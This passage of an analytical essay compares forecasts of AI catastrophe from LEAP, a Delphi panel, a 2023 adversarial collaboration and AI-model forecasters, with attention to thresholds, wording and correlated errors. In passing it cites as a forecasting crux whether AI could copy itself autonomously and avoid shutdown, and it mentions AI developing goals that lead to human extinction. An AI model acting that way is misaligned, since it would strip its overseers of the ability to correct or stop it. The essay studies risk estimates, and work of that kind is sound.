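Finally, LEAP's question concerned a single event, while a Delphi expert could have added up losses over five years. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Even if AI progress is slow, LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses rise in a straight line between those years, the total for 2026 to 2030 will be about $170 billion. AI will cause only part of this, but an expert who added that part to losses from other kinds of fraud could reach $100 billion without any single disaster. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

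Self-selection may also explain some of the difference, and Saeri and colleagues say that experts rating only their own specialism could add to it. They also note that their panel was made up of risk specialists rather than forecasters with good records.

The many differences between the panels push their estimates in both directions, so the panels could agree closely or differ severalfold about harms that cost $100 billion. The Delphi panel gave no separate estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity, so the panels do not contradict each other on that. Saeri and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that tournaments use a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of their one million. The financial and political harms that also count as "catastrophic" probably matter more than this difference in deaths.

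An organiser could measure the effect of wording by randomly giving half of one panel LEAP's question and the other half the Delphi question. If the two halves' answers differed as much as the published ones do, the wording would be enough to explain the gap.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters in 2023

The 22 people who debated AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 all answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned experts.

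For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. Their main task was to search for informative questions that would resolve by 2030, which the Institute calls *cruxes*. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the concerned group spent a median of 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4, not to the project's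 arguments.

This gap depended partly on the threshold. When the Institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%, a ratio of about 30, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Many sceptics apparently thought a disaster could kill billions without ending civilisation for good.

The Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of their disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants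 from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An example from the Institute shows why even a good crux changes estimates so little. One answer to the crux question would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, and the other would lower it to 0.4%. The question is informative for the sceptic, but neither answer brings their estimate close to 20%.

Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would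 be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These answers came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

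This is good evidence about why these 22 people disagreed but weak evidence about how common their views are, because the Institute chose them for their strong disagreement. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The practical disagreement was also smaller than one would expect from these estimates. One sceptic thought the same policies were warranted whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

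Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow. The finding weakens the sceptics' assumption of slow change. It does less to settle the dispute about catastrophe, because progress in most AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group.

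### When agreement counts as confirmation

For both groups in 2023, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks this was mainly because people expected their peers to respond to new evidence. It is reasonable to learn from well-informed colleagues, but when ten people change their minds together, they may all be relying on the same piece of evidence.

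The same can be true of organisations. LEAP and AIRO give fairly similar estimates for 2030, 0.3% and 0.47%, but the Forecasting Research Institute runs both. It also ran the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration, and Tetlock took part in both of those and in AIRO. People who work together tend to define catastrophe the same way and choose similar background material, so their projects can share mistakes. AIRO's models also search the web, where they can find LEAP's published estimates.

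Suppose each body's estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The table shows the typical error of the geometric mean of their estimates for different levels of correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | One body | Two bodies | Four bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 5.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 7.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 0.8 | 10-fold | 8.9-fold | 8.4-fold |

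With a correlation of 0.8, four bodies that agree are hardly better than one.

AIRO's four models are not independent forecasters either, since two companies made them all, from training data that probably overlaps heavily. But their estimates are not simply copies of one another or of LEAP's. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must each have given at least 4.5%. Anthropic's two models therefore differed by a factor of three or more. AIRO's median for 2050 was also three times LEAP's, which would be odd if the models had copied LEAP's estimate.

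To test for dependence, two panels could privately compare their membership lists and publish the number of people they share. The Institute could also run AIRO's models twice, once normally and once with access blocked to every page that mentions an existing estimate of AI risk, though the models might still reproduce estimates from their training data. If two bodies have answered the same resolved questions, an evaluator can check whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

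Different reasoning is also a sign that two panels' estimates are independent. If one panel reaches 2% by studying past technologies and another by analysing how AI systems fail, their agreement is more informative than if both cite the same survey.

Agreement between the Delphi study and LEAP would be stronger evidence than agreement between LEAP and AIRO, because the Delphi study comes from a different team and used a different panel and method. But the Delphi study and LEAP measured different things, so their current results can't confirm each other. Saeri and colleagues could make them comparable by asking their 272 experts LEAP's question about the death of a tenth of humanity.
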